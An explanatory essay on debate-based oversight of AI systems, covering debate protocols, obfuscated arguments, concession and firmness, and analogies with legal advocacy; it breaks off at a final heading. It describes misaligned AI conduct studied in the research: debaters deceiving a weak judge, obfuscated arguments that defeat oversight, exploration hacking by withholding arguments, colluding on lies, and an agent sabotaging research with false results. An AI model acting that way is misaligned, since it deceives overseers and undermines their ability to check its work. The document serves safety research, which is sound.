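# How firmly AI debaters should hold assigned positions in debate-based oversight

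## What is debate-based oversight, and what does it mean to hold a position?

Debate-based oversight is a method of supervising AI systems in which two AIs argue about the answer to a question, usually from opposite sides, and a judge reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. The judge may be a person or a weaker model. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, which aims to keep supervision accurate when the supervised system knows more or reasons better than its supervisor. Some versions of debate require an AI to defend a false answer. How hard that AI should argue, and when it should concede, depends a good deal on the version.

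Debate-based oversight is meant to address a weakness in how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score a model's outputs, and training makes the model produce more outputs like those that scored well. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful but not necessarily to be truthful. Replacing the human raters with a weaker AI does not solve the problem, because the stronger model can also learn which errors the weaker one misses.

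### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving the judge a second AI as help. Both agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One agent's win is the other's loss. The agents train by playing against copies of themselves, as Go programs do, with the verdict as the reward. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which the paper treats as an empirical question.

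The original game's worked example is a choice of vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent can say nothing more to change the judge's mind, and resigns. If Alice had said "Wait, no... Hawaii!" on her second turn, she should have lost, since Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. So the game penalizes a debater for changing its answer midway, but it lets a beaten debater resign.

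In the 2018 game, the agents choose which answers to defend and may even choose the same one. Irving and colleagues contrast this with legal argument and competitive debating, where the sides are fixed, but they assigned sides in their own experiment. Two agents saw an image of a handwritten digit and revealed it pixel by pixel to a classifier that could see nothing else. To test whether honesty wins, the experimenters designated one agent as honest and the other as a liar. With six pixels, the honest agent won 88.9% of games when the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the liar could change its claim during the game. Much of the later experimental work also assigned sides.

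### Training a model and helping a judge decide

The proposal is to use debate during training, after which the agents can state their answers without debating. For example, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single Google model both to solve mathematics problems and to critique the solutions. A weaker judge model, which stayed fixed throughout training, voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes backed the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

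Debate can also help a judge make a decision, in which case the verdict itself is what matters. In Rahman and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with strong prior views read AI debates about COVID-19 and then judged whether claims were true. Many experiments fall between this use and training. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues prompted existing models to debate without training them, and used the judge's accuracy as a proxy for how useful the debates would be in training.

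A concession gives a judge who has to decide now information that is often very useful. In training, a debater that concedes also gives up any remaining chance of persuading the judge, and the resulting low reward penalizes the honest admission along with the bad answer that made it necessary.

### Who chooses the side

Suppose the question is whether a short piece of code has a bug. The function should return the largest number in a list. It starts with a running maximum of 0, goes through the list, updates the maximum whenever a number is larger, and returns the result. Given 3, 8 and 5, it returns 8. Given −5 and −2, it returns 0, which is not in the list. So the function has a bug, but tests that use only positive numbers won't reveal it.

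In an assigned-position debate, the protocol gives "no bug" to one debater and "bug" to the other, regardless of what either would have answered if asked. Khan and colleagues used this format in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) and also swapped the sides, so that each debater argued for both answers. A prompt in Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tells debaters, "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your stance." Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, make the same rule part of their formal definition of debate. A debater's answer *a*(*t*) must equal *a*(0) at every turn *t*, so every debate ends in disagreement and the judge has to settle it.

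In open debate, one debater, the protagonist, argues for the answer it prefers, and the other, the antagonist, argues for the remaining answer. If the model has missed the bug, the protagonist defends the function and the antagonist has the useful job of attacking it. If the model has spotted the bug, the antagonist has to defend broken code. Kenton and colleagues, who introduced the format in 2024, reused their assigned-position transcripts instead of running new debates. They asked the model each question directly and labeled as protagonist the debater whose side matched the model's answer. The debaters in those transcripts had still been told which side to argue.

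In proposer-critic debate, one model produces a piece of work, such as a function, and a second assesses it. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic may agree or disagree, must then keep that stance for the rest of the round, and can win alongside the proposer. In a 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues tried two prompts for the critic. One told it to confirm correct solutions and object only to material flaws, and the other told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Under either prompt, the critic's reward was one minus the solver's, so a critic that followed the first prompt by truthfully confirming a correct solution lowered its own score.

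Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Michael and colleagues picked the consultant's answer at random, so half the time the judge heard only a skilled case for the wrong answer. They meant this as a worst-case version of RLHF. In open consultancy, a term from Roger's post *Open consultancy* (2024), the AI chooses its answer. The choice of baseline affects how good debate looks. Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy because forcing a model to defend answers it would not endorse can make ordinary consultancy artificially weak.

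### Discussions that aim at agreement

A separate line of research is also called debate. In Du and colleagues' *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), several copies of a model each answer a question, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers to try to reach a common one. There is no outside judge. In the version that *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) examines, a majority vote after the last round decides the final answer. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes debate for oversight, which helps a judge assess answers that the judge may be unable to produce or check alone, from debate for answer generation, which tries to improve what the models jointly produce.

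Findings about firmness in consensus discussions do not necessarily apply to assigned-position debates. Participants in a consensus discussion are supposed to revise their answers, and a model that gives in to a mistaken majority directly damages the output. In an assigned-position debate, changing sides breaks the rules, and if a debater does give in, the judge can still rule for the position it abandoned. A model that gives in to its peers when the task is to agree may well do the same in a debate, but this has to be tested with the model instructed to win.

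Counting phrases like "You're right" is also a poor measure of whether a model has changed its position. Qian told models to take a friendly or a hostile tone when discussing opinion questions. At least 70% of replies expressed strong agreement under the friendly instruction and fewer than 20% did under the hostile one, yet the models' final answers matched their initial ones in over 90% of comparisons.

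Jiang and colleagues built a hybrid protocol in which two models that disagree look for the specific point that their disagreement depends on. After each exchange, either model may keep its answer or adopt the other's, and a weaker judge then checks the result. Because the protocol doesn't assign fixed sides, its results are much better evidence about debaters who are free to concede than about debaters who must keep their assigned positions.

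### Four kinds of pressure

Firmness is how far a debater keeps defending its position under pressure. Identifying the source of that pressure makes firmness easier to study.

Holding a position can mean keeping it when the opponent argues well. In the code debate, the opponent might point out that starting the running best at 0 fails whenever every number is negative. The other debater can follow this reasoning and try to answer it. If it has no answer, it can resign in the 2018 game, but under a no-concession prompt it has to keep arguing.

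Part of holding a position is keeping it when the judge signals a preference for the other side. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge gave a probability for each answer on every turn, and the debaters could see these probabilities. A debater's score was the logarithm of the final probability on its own side, so raising that probability from 20% to 30% improved the score even if the debater still lost. The judge also received a small penalty for each extra round. The experimenters did not apply this penalty to the debaters, because it would have given a debater who expected to lose a reason to lose sooner.

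A judge can exert this pull before the debate starts. In their 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues told each model about a judge who would probably disagree with it, then let the model choose a side. The models tended to choose the judge's side. This looks like sycophancy, agreeing with a view because someone holds it, but it is also a sensible tactic for a debater trying to win, and we can't tell the two apart from the choice alone. The same group's later study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), recorded the judges' prior beliefs and hid them from the debaters.

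New evidence differs from an argument because the other side cannot reasonably dispute it. In experiments by Michael and colleagues, debaters could quote a story that the judge had not read, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so that the judge could rely on them. For code, the equivalent is to run the function on −5 and −2 and see that it returns 0. A debater that denies a printed output is misreporting a fact, whereas one that resists a sound argument may just have failed to follow it.

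The remaining pressure on a debater to abandon its position is its own private belief that the other side is right. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, debaters reasoned in a section that the judge never saw, so a model could work out that the function was broken and then tell the judge it was fine. Defending a false answer is not always lying. As Carro and colleagues stress in the 2025 paper, a lie requires the speaker to believe the claim is false, and a debater assigned the wrong side may sincerely think it is right. Private belief can also weaken a debate. In the 2026 study, Carro and colleagues worried that models trained to be truthful would drift toward arguing the same position in different words, so they required each debater to keep to a line of reasoning consistent with its side.

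### Conceding, capitulating and digging in

In the code example, suppose one debater defends "no bug" and its opponent offers the list −5 and −2. Somebody runs the function on that list, and the output is 0. The debater then says that the function fails on lists of negative numbers and that it has no defense left. This is a justified concession because the test result bears directly on whether the function has a bug.

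The debater arguing that there is a bug is correct. The judge remarks that the code looks fine and passed three quick tests, all on positive numbers. If the debater then apologizes and agrees that the function works, it has capitulated, because those tests have no bearing on its claim about negative numbers.

The "no bug" debater would be defending its position obstinately if, after seeing the 0, it just repeated that the function returned 8 for the earlier list or suggested without grounds that the test must have gone wrong.

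Jiang and colleagues call a switch from a wrong answer to the right one recovery, and a switch from right to wrong overthinking. They call keeping a right answer persistence and keeping a wrong one stubbornness. These labels depend only on the debater's first and final answers. If the "no bug" debater had given in merely because the judge sounded doubtful, its switch to the right answer would still count as recovery.

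Telling these cases apart requires knowing what caused the change. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) investigated this in a consensus setting by asking models to reconsider an answer under three conditions: with no outside input, after seeing only other models' answers, and after seeing their reasoning too. On questions where the models had disagreed, 37% of answers changed with no outside input. So the opponent may not be the cause of some apparent concessions in a debate.

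The debater assigned the "no bug" side can also concede that the function returns 0 for −5 and −2 but keep defending its side, by arguing that the program only ever passes the function prices, which are never negative. Whether this is persuasive depends on what the function is for. Another debater could defend the same side by falsely telling the judge that the function returns −2 for those inputs. Both debaters hold their position equally firmly, but only the second has failed in candor, the duty to be truthful with the judge about facts and evidence. A rule against abandoning an assigned position requires a debater to keep defending its answer, but doesn't require it to misreport what the code returns.

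## Does the theory of debate need debaters who never give way?

The theory needs debaters that try to win. How long they defend a position depends on what they can gain by continuing, and in most of the protocols that theorists have analyzed, the best strategy includes conceding a lot during the debate.

### Why honesty is supposed to win

Irving and colleagues expect honest play at a Nash equilibrium of the 2018 game, where neither agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether the function from the code example has a bug, with Alice answering first and Bob replying once. If Alice says there is no bug, Bob can name the list −5 and −2, the judge can run the function on it, and Alice loses. If Alice says there is a bug and names that list herself, Bob has no reply that survives the same check. If Alice can foresee these replies, she will pick the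 answer that has no winning reply, which here is the true one.

Longer debates repeat this reasoning at every turn. Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play gives the right answer to every problem in the class PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a moderate amount of memory, though it may take an astronomical amount of time. The judge only has to make a quick check at the end of the debate.

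In this argument, debaters hold firm only because of the reward for winning. An agent with a good reply left will use it, because resigning would give the opponent the win. An agent in a lost position against a perfect opponent has no reason to prefer arguing on or resigning, since it loses either way. Against an imperfect opponent it should argue on, since the opponent may slip. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go, where a player who is behind may start a large fight to improve the odds of an upset. A losing debater might search for a subtle argument that turns out to matter, or it might try to mislead the judge. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could award a graded score, so that a desperate move lowers the debater's expected score. They also consider using a new agent for every turn, because the seventh "Alice" would gain nothing by defending a lie that the second one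 told. The judge would then have to score individual statements, which can be much harder than picking an overall winner.

The proof gives both agents unlimited computing power and assumes a judge who checks the last step correctly. In practice, the agents must also be about equally strong, since a much stronger liar could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Training must also settle near the equilibrium. It might instead go in circles, with both agents becoming honest and forgetting how to expose lies, until one goes back to lying and wins for a while. Irving and colleagues hope that nearly optimal play is also nearly honest, but they call this "far from a solid argument."

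Irving and colleagues make the two agents compete instead of rewarding both whenever both are honest. They chose this because the judge has no independent test of honesty, so agents rewarded together could collude on lies that sound consistent.

### How conceding most points settles the question

A debater can stick to its overall answer while accepting nearly everything its opponent says. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting the primes in an enormous range, and a small range works the same way. The six primes up to 16 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. Under the rules she must split the total, so she says four lie between 1 and 8 and three between 9 and 16. Bob accepts the first half and disputes the second. Alice then puts one prime between 9 and 12 and two between 13 and 16, and Bob again disputes only the second range. She puts one in 13–14 and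 one in 15–16. Bob disputes the latter, and Alice has to say that 15 is prime. The judge, who so far has only checked that Alice's numbers add up, now checks whether 15 is prime.

By the end Bob has conceded 15 of the 16 numbers, and he wins because of it. If he had disputed everything, the judge would have had to check all 16. But Bob loses if he concedes the range that contains the error. For a billion numbers, the same procedure takes about 30 splits.

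Narrowing can even help a judge who doesn't know the subject. In another of the 2018 examples, two agents argue about a long proof in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. They agree on three statements, and Alice says that a fourth is false. The judge doesn't know what the terms mean but can see that the fourth follows from the other three, and rules against her. Alice can't keep rejecting one statement after another, because she committed at the start to where the first flaw was.

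A debater can also concede a point by staying silent. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two people, Alice and Bob, argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice describes a pixel and Bob doesn't reveal it to prove her wrong, he has in effect admitted that she is telling the truth. In competitive debating, speakers lose credit for every argument they leave unanswered. But an AI debater needs to refute only one of its opponent's points, so the judge may need explicit instructions not to penalize it for ignoring the rest.

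Under the 2018 proposal, the judge should also reward a debater for admitting that it can't answer a question, as long as it can defend that admission against an opponent who says the question is answerable. Without that condition, debaters could safely plead ignorance on every question.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

Bob could narrow the prime-counting dispute because he knew which half was wrong. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that in debates between people, the honest debater often doesn't know where the error is. In what they call the problem of obfuscated arguments, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument is long, only a few steps are flawed, and neither debater can tell which.

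The standard example is a number that is the product of two huge primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to find the factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and says that each range contains no factor. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false. If he picks a range at random, he has one chance in ten of being right, and Alice can then split that range into ten more. After six splits, his chance of having picked the right range every time is one in a million.

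Conceding doesn't help the judge here, because each of the ten claims is probably true, but if Bob accepts them all, he has accepted a false conclusion. Insisting that there's a mistake somewhere doesn't help much either, because a dishonest critic would say the same about a long, correct proof. Barnes and Christiano point out that every step the judge checks in the correct proof will be right, and so will almost every step in the flawed one.

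They don't think the factoring example would defeat a debate, since Bob could explain why nobody should expect him to find the factor. Their physics questions worried them more. For all the questions they were studying, they could build obfuscated arguments that they couldn't tell from honest ones. A debater can build one by picking a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it's wrong, arguing from it, and repeating. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support almost anything. Honest arguments can look just as unwieldy. In the honest argument trees they published for comparison, less than half of each tree had about 30 nodes, and the debaters' largest disagreement at an endpoint was roughly 100% versus 96% confidence. A judge would often have to be at least 99% sure to side with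 the honest debater at such points.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only with arguments that are small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to stand unless they contain many flaws. Later protocols have pursued both options.

### Writing out the whole argument

One solution is to show the opponent every step of the argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice writes out a complete argument that a person could in principle check line by line. Bob then either points to one faulty step or lets the argument stand, and the judge checks only the step he names. The computation the honest debater needs grows polynomially with the task, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

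In this protocol, the matter is decided in Alice's favor if Bob doesn't object. Objecting to everything would tend to make Bob lose whenever Alice was right, while never objecting would let every error through.

The protocol can also handle matters of opinion. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she excludes a study as badly designed. She has to estimate how likely a person is to agree with her, say 75%. If Bob objects, human raters vote, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. So she doesn't have to defend the exclusion as if it were certain. The number of ratings needed grows with the square of the final answer's sensitivity to small changes in such probabilities.

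The main drawback is the length of the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation can be short for an AI but still far too long to write out in a form that people can check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens if the human judge is wrong about some questions.

The judge doesn't have to read much. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out the result of every step in a computation, and Bob either accepts the results or points to one error. For a computation of *m* elementary steps, the judge has to read at most about log₂ *m* + 3 bits, enough to locate the disputed step and see its result and two inputs. A million steps require about 23 bits. The paper assumes all-powerful debaters, so it doesn't show whether a real debater could find the error.

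### Giving probabilities instead of taking a side

The other option is to stop requiring Bob to say where the error is. Barnes and Christiano had already noticed that judging debaters by how sure they sound rewards the wrong one. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and one debater says 98% while the other says 99.99%. If the judge favors whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability, the overconfident debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano switched to a scoring rule based on the logarithm of the stated probability, under which the overconfident debater loses more on the rare miss than it gains the rest of the time.

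Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, built a protocol around probabilities. Alice, the prover, states an answer and splits it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination. Alice picks a subclaim where she thinks his probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She then splits that subclaim, Bob gives new estimates, and the protocol compares them with his earlier one. Alice earns points in proportion to the difference if she predicted its direction correctly, and loses points if she didn't. At the last level, human judgment replaces Bob's new estimates.

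In the factoring example, Bob knows that the number isn't prime but not where its factor is, so he can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each has a 10% chance of being that range. Alice will probably pick an empty range, where his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. After the next split, it is off by one point. She earns almost nothing, and because the burden is on her to find an error in his numbers, Bob wins without conceding any of the ten claims or insisting that any particular one is false.

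Now suppose Alice is honest and has a correct proof with 100 steps, all of them necessary. A dishonest Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each has a 1% chance of being the one. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so Alice can't point to a large error in any of them, yet together they imply that her conclusion is false. Bob used the same strategy honestly in the factoring case, and the protocol provides no way to distinguish the honest use from the dishonest one.

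The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is changed with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of judging a drug by the majority of published studies, two-thirds of which find it effective. Overturning that majority requires discrediting a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favorable ones. Errors that hit each favorable study with probability 1/4 can flip the result every time, so ρ is 4. For the 100-step proof, ρ is 100. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ at each level of the debate, so an honest Alice eventually gains more from exposing Bob's errors than she lost earlier.

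If the argument isn't stable, Bob can still defeat a false claim, but a true claim that depends on many delicate steps may also lose. The protocol gives up some correct answers for safety, which seems reasonable when the steps depend on fallible human judgment. It is a poor fit for mathematical proofs, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking by machine instead.

The theorem has other limits. Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, so each split can have only a few. The guarantee holds on average across questions, and for a Bob whose strategy is tailored to a particular Alice. The proof builds that strategy with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so it shows that a reasonably small strategy exists but not that training would find it. Three of the paper's authors also found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an early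 preprint, which was caused by its definition of stability.

### Challenging a claim without disbelieving it

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, obtain stronger guarantees for the same class of problems with a simpler rule. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities set by a formula, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

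Suppose Alice argues that most papers on a topic support a claim because two-thirds of them do. If there is really no majority, at least a quarter of the papers she counted as supporting the claim don't support it, so checking one of those at random has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single mistake would overturn the result, and Bob can reject the argument as too fragile.

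Bob doesn't have to think the paper he picks is bad, because his challenge works like a tax audit and doesn't depend on his private opinion of the subclaim. So the protocol only requires the second debater to follow the procedure, not to be stubborn or willing to yield.

Over *d* levels, the chance of catching a false answer in one run is at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, and about 300 runs would catch a false answer 99% of the time. Checking every endpoint of a three-level tree with 99 subclaims per split would take almost a million judgments. Li and colleagues show that honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does, whereas the prover-estimator guarantee held only on average. They also prove that no protocol that treats human judgments as a black box can need substantially fewer of them. But Alice must still be able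 to find a sturdy argument and answer all its parts, and the human must judge the last subclaim correctly.

Debate may not need an opponent when the result of an argument stays the same even if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. For such arguments, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, designed proofs in which a single AI convinces a much weaker checker, who can spot-check a few of the answers. Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two equally capable models with the right incentives, one of which is truthful. In the 2018 argument, the incentives are supposed to make debaters truthful, so the objection matters most where lying is easier than refuting a lie, as with obfuscated arguments.

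### What training would still have to achieve

These theorems describe good play, but a developer would also need reasons to think that a trained model plays well. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what those reasons might be. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The company would have to show that debate training has made the agent good at the game, that good play means mostly correct answers, that continued training keeps the error rate low during use, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors. The authors don't think anyone can make a strong version of this argument yet.

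The biggest gaps in Buhl and colleagues' work include exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids strategies that would earn a high reward so that training never reinforces them. A debater might withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it, which would look to a judge like an honest concession. To test for this, Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing one debater and training its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward doesn't fall much, it probably wasn't holding back. Their approach also requires that human judges, or models that imitate them, make no large systematic errors, and they expect this to be among the hardest parts.

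Most of the theory also assumes that the debaters already know how the judge decides. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. Their debaters face a series of questions and have to work out the judge's standards from the verdicts. In some problems the researchers constructed, opposed debaters could never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learned them after a fixed number of mistakes. The cooperating opponent still raises objections, but in good faith, to get informative verdicts. We don't know how common such problems are, but they show that fierce opposition can be right for debaters that already know the judge's standards and wrong for those still learning them.

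Judging errors can also be serious. Lechner and colleagues found problems in which every wrong verdict leads to several wrong answers, and choosing a harder problem can make the number per verdict arbitrarily large.

### What yielding does to a judge's accuracy

Many experiments use assigned-position debate, which is simpler than any of these protocols. The following model only illustrates what concessions could do in that format.

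The debater on the correct side holds its position to the end with probability *a*, and the debater on the wrong side does so with probability *b*, independently. If both hold, the judge is right with probability *q*. If only one concedes, the judge sides with the other. If both concede, the judge guesses. The judge's accuracy is then

*abq* + *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/2.

The case in which only the correct side concedes adds nothing, because the judge is then always wrong. With *q* = 0.76, the results are:

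| Correct side holds (*a*) | Wrong side holds (*b*) | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.59 |
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

When both sides are equally firm, the formula simplifies to ½ + *a*²(*q* − ½), so concessions unrelated to the truth reduce accuracy for any judge who does better than chance. Conceding helps only if the wrong side does it more often, by a fairly large margin. If the wrong side concedes 40% of the time, the correct side can concede at most about 15% of the time before the judge would do better with two debaters who never concede. With a better judge, at *q* = 0.9, that limit falls to about 5%.

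The model leaves out partial concessions, which matter most in the prime-counting debate, and real judges wouldn't always trust a lone concession. Two copies of one AI model might also tend to concede on the same questions, which would violate the assumption that they concede independently.

The last row of the table shows what an obfuscated argument might produce. A debater told to concede whenever it can't locate the flaw would often give up a correct answer. Its opponent, defending the wrong answer, would rarely have to concede because it would face no specific objection, so the judge would do worse than chance.

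## Why does the law let advocates argue for positions they may not believe?

Courts have long relied on advocates who argue the side they are assigned. A lawyer who thinks a client is probably guilty may still make the best case for acquittal, much as an AI debater assigned "no bug" has to defend a function it suspects is broken. Some justifications for this are that it helps the judge reach the right verdict, while others rest on the lawyer's duties to the client, and an AI debater usually has no client.

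### What the role requires

Philosophers call the usual account of the lawyer's job the standard conception. Luban and Wendel (2017), in *Philosophical Legal Ethics*, divide it into three principles. Partisanship means zealously pursuing the client's lawful interests. Neutrality means not taking sides on whether the client's aims are morally good. Non-accountability means that a lawyer who helps a client act immorally is exempt from moral criticism for helping. The legal scholar William Simon gave the first precise definition of the conception in 1978 and fiercely criticized it. Ted Schneyer, another legal scholar, later argued that the conception philosophers were attacking was not standard at all.

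The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct that states adapt for their own lawyers. Under Model Rule 1.2(b), representing a client does not mean endorsing the client's political, business or moral views or activities. The same rule appears in Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.2 Scope of Representation*, and it expressly covers lawyers who represent someone by appointment. Warner (2021), in *The Role of Attorney Conscience*, calls this a rule of "attorney amorality" and defends it. An appointed lawyer is the closest legal equivalent of a debater with an assigned answer, since neither of them chose the side.

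Rule 1.2(b) limits what people should infer from a lawyer taking a case. Other rules still restrict the lawyer from misstating the evidence.

### Johnson's bad cause and Brougham's queen

In 1768 James Boswell asked Samuel Johnson whether practicing law damages a person's sense of honesty. Johnson thought not, provided that lawyers gave clients their true opinion, stated facts fairly and told the judge no lies. When Boswell asked about supporting a cause that the lawyer knows to be bad, Johnson answered that the lawyer doesn't know this until the judge decides. The lawyer has only concluded that the arguments are weak, and may be mistaken. Johnson said that if an argument that fails to convince the lawyer does convince the judge, the lawyer is wrong and the judge is right.

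This is more plausible for some questions than for others. If two companies disagree about what a contract obliges them to do, a court's ruling settles the matter between them, but no ruling can settle whether the function from the code example returns 0 for −5 and −2. Debate-based oversight is also meant for judges who know less than the debaters, so a debater can't conclude from winning that it was right. But Johnson's point about fallibility still applies, because a model that privately thinks its side is wrong may be mistaken, and if it stops arguing, the judge may never find out.

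Boswell also worried about lawyers who pretend to feel strongly about a case. Johnson replied that nobody is deceived, because everybody knows that clients pay for the performance. He added that a lawyer would no more carry the habit into private life than a tumbler would walk down the street on his hands. For an AI debater, Johnson's first point holds only if the judge knows that the protocol assigned the sides. His second point is a prediction about character, which researchers can test in a trained model.

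In 1820, half a century after Johnson's conversation, the barrister Henry Brougham took a much more extreme view of an advocate's loyalty. He was defending Queen Caroline before the House of Lords against a bill that accused her of adultery. He told the Lords that an advocate "knows, in the discharge of that office, but one person in the world," the client. He said the advocate must protect that client whatever suffering he causes to others, even if he throws his country into confusion.

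Brougham was hinting that he had damaging material about the King, Caroline's husband, and would use it if he had to. He held it back for the time being because attacking the King would make him seem to be excusing offenses that he denied had taken place. He also admitted that the Queen had gone to live in Italy and had kept less distinguished company there than in England, but he blamed the Lords for this because their own families had deserted her. So even an advocate who claimed to recognize no duty except to his client conceded a fact when denying it would have been useless, and he used the concession to argue her case.

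The speech also shows how a committed opponent can help a tribunal. The Attorney-General had promised to prove that the Queen appeared unusually late on the morning after a suspicious night in Naples. Brougham pointed out that the prosecution's own witness, a maid named Demont, had testified that the Queen was up at the usual time. Brougham had every reason to check the opening speech line by line for such discrepancies, though someone with no stake in the case might have noticed this one too.

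### Keeping the judge from deciding too early

Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher, and John Randall, a lawyer, made the best-known argument that partisan advocacy helps the judge in their 1958 report for a joint conference of the American Bar Association and the Association of American Law Schools. They argued that a judge who hears a case without advocates needs a provisional theory of it to tell which facts are relevant. But the theory tends to become a fixed conclusion, even when the judge is neither lazy nor prejudiced. Evidence that fits the theory makes a strong impression, and evidence against it gets less attention.

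Two advocates who argue for opposite readings of the case keep the question open while the judge examines the details. In principle the judge could build both cases alone, but would have to identify with each side in turn strongly enough to find its best arguments, and then distrust both results.

In the code debate, a judge who sees three successful tests on positive numbers may conclude that the function works and treat a fourth as confirmation. A debater who keeps bringing up negative numbers gives the judge a reason to run a different kind of test, even if the debater doesn't believe the function is broken. Fuller and Randall's argument therefore supports holding a position against a judge's first impression. It gives much less support to a debater who keeps arguing after the test has returned 0 without having anything new to say about the result. Fuller and Randall thought that advocates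 played their role badly when the desire to win led them to obscure a dispute.

The philosopher David Luban answered arguments of this kind in his essay "The Adversary System Excuse." He objected that the adversary system's need for partisan lawyers justifies their conduct only to the extent that the system finds the truth and defends rights, and it does both imperfectly. He concluded that the system provides at best a weak, pragmatic justification for what lawyers do.

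In their joint history, Luban and Wendel accept the argument for disputes about law, where lawyers have no secrets to conceal and no witnesses to discredit. Hearing both sides at full strength will almost certainly help the judge in those disputes. But in a dispute about facts, an advocate's job includes protecting the client's secrets and casting doubt on the other side's evidence, even when the advocate knows the other side is right. Luban and Wendel argue that nobody sane, choosing between two attractive jobs, would hire two lawyers to argue for one job each using every litigator's trick, including suppressing important facts.

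The job example assumes that better advice is available, for instance from a friend who knows both employers and will be frank about them. Someone who couldn't check any adviser's claims, and had no particular reason to trust one, might prefer two advisers with an incentive to expose each other's mistakes. A person supervising a stronger AI is in roughly that situation. This argument supports having opposing advisers, but not the tricks that make the example so unappealing, because suppressing facts makes mistakes harder to expose.

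Some AI debates resemble legal argument in that the judge can see everything the debaters can. If the debate is about a function that they can all read and run, the debaters can argue as hard as they like about what the results mean. Others, such as Michael and colleagues' debates about a story the judge hadn't read, are closer to a factual trial. A debater there could mislead the judge by leaving out a passage, even if every quotation was genuine.

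Luban and Wendel also point out that nobody can measure how often courts get the facts wrong, because when a trial fails to uncover the truth, the truth stays hidden. Psychologists have tested parts of the argument in experiments, and researchers who study AI debate can change the rules and choose questions whose answers they already know. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 25 Wasserstrom, "Lawyers as Professionals"*, a teaching handout, compares the adversary system with a version that has slightly different rules. This comparison is more useful than the one defenders of the system make when they often claim that it finds facts better than any individual's private judgment, because a developer deciding how firm to make a debater is also choosing between slightly different rules.

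### Defending a person's rights

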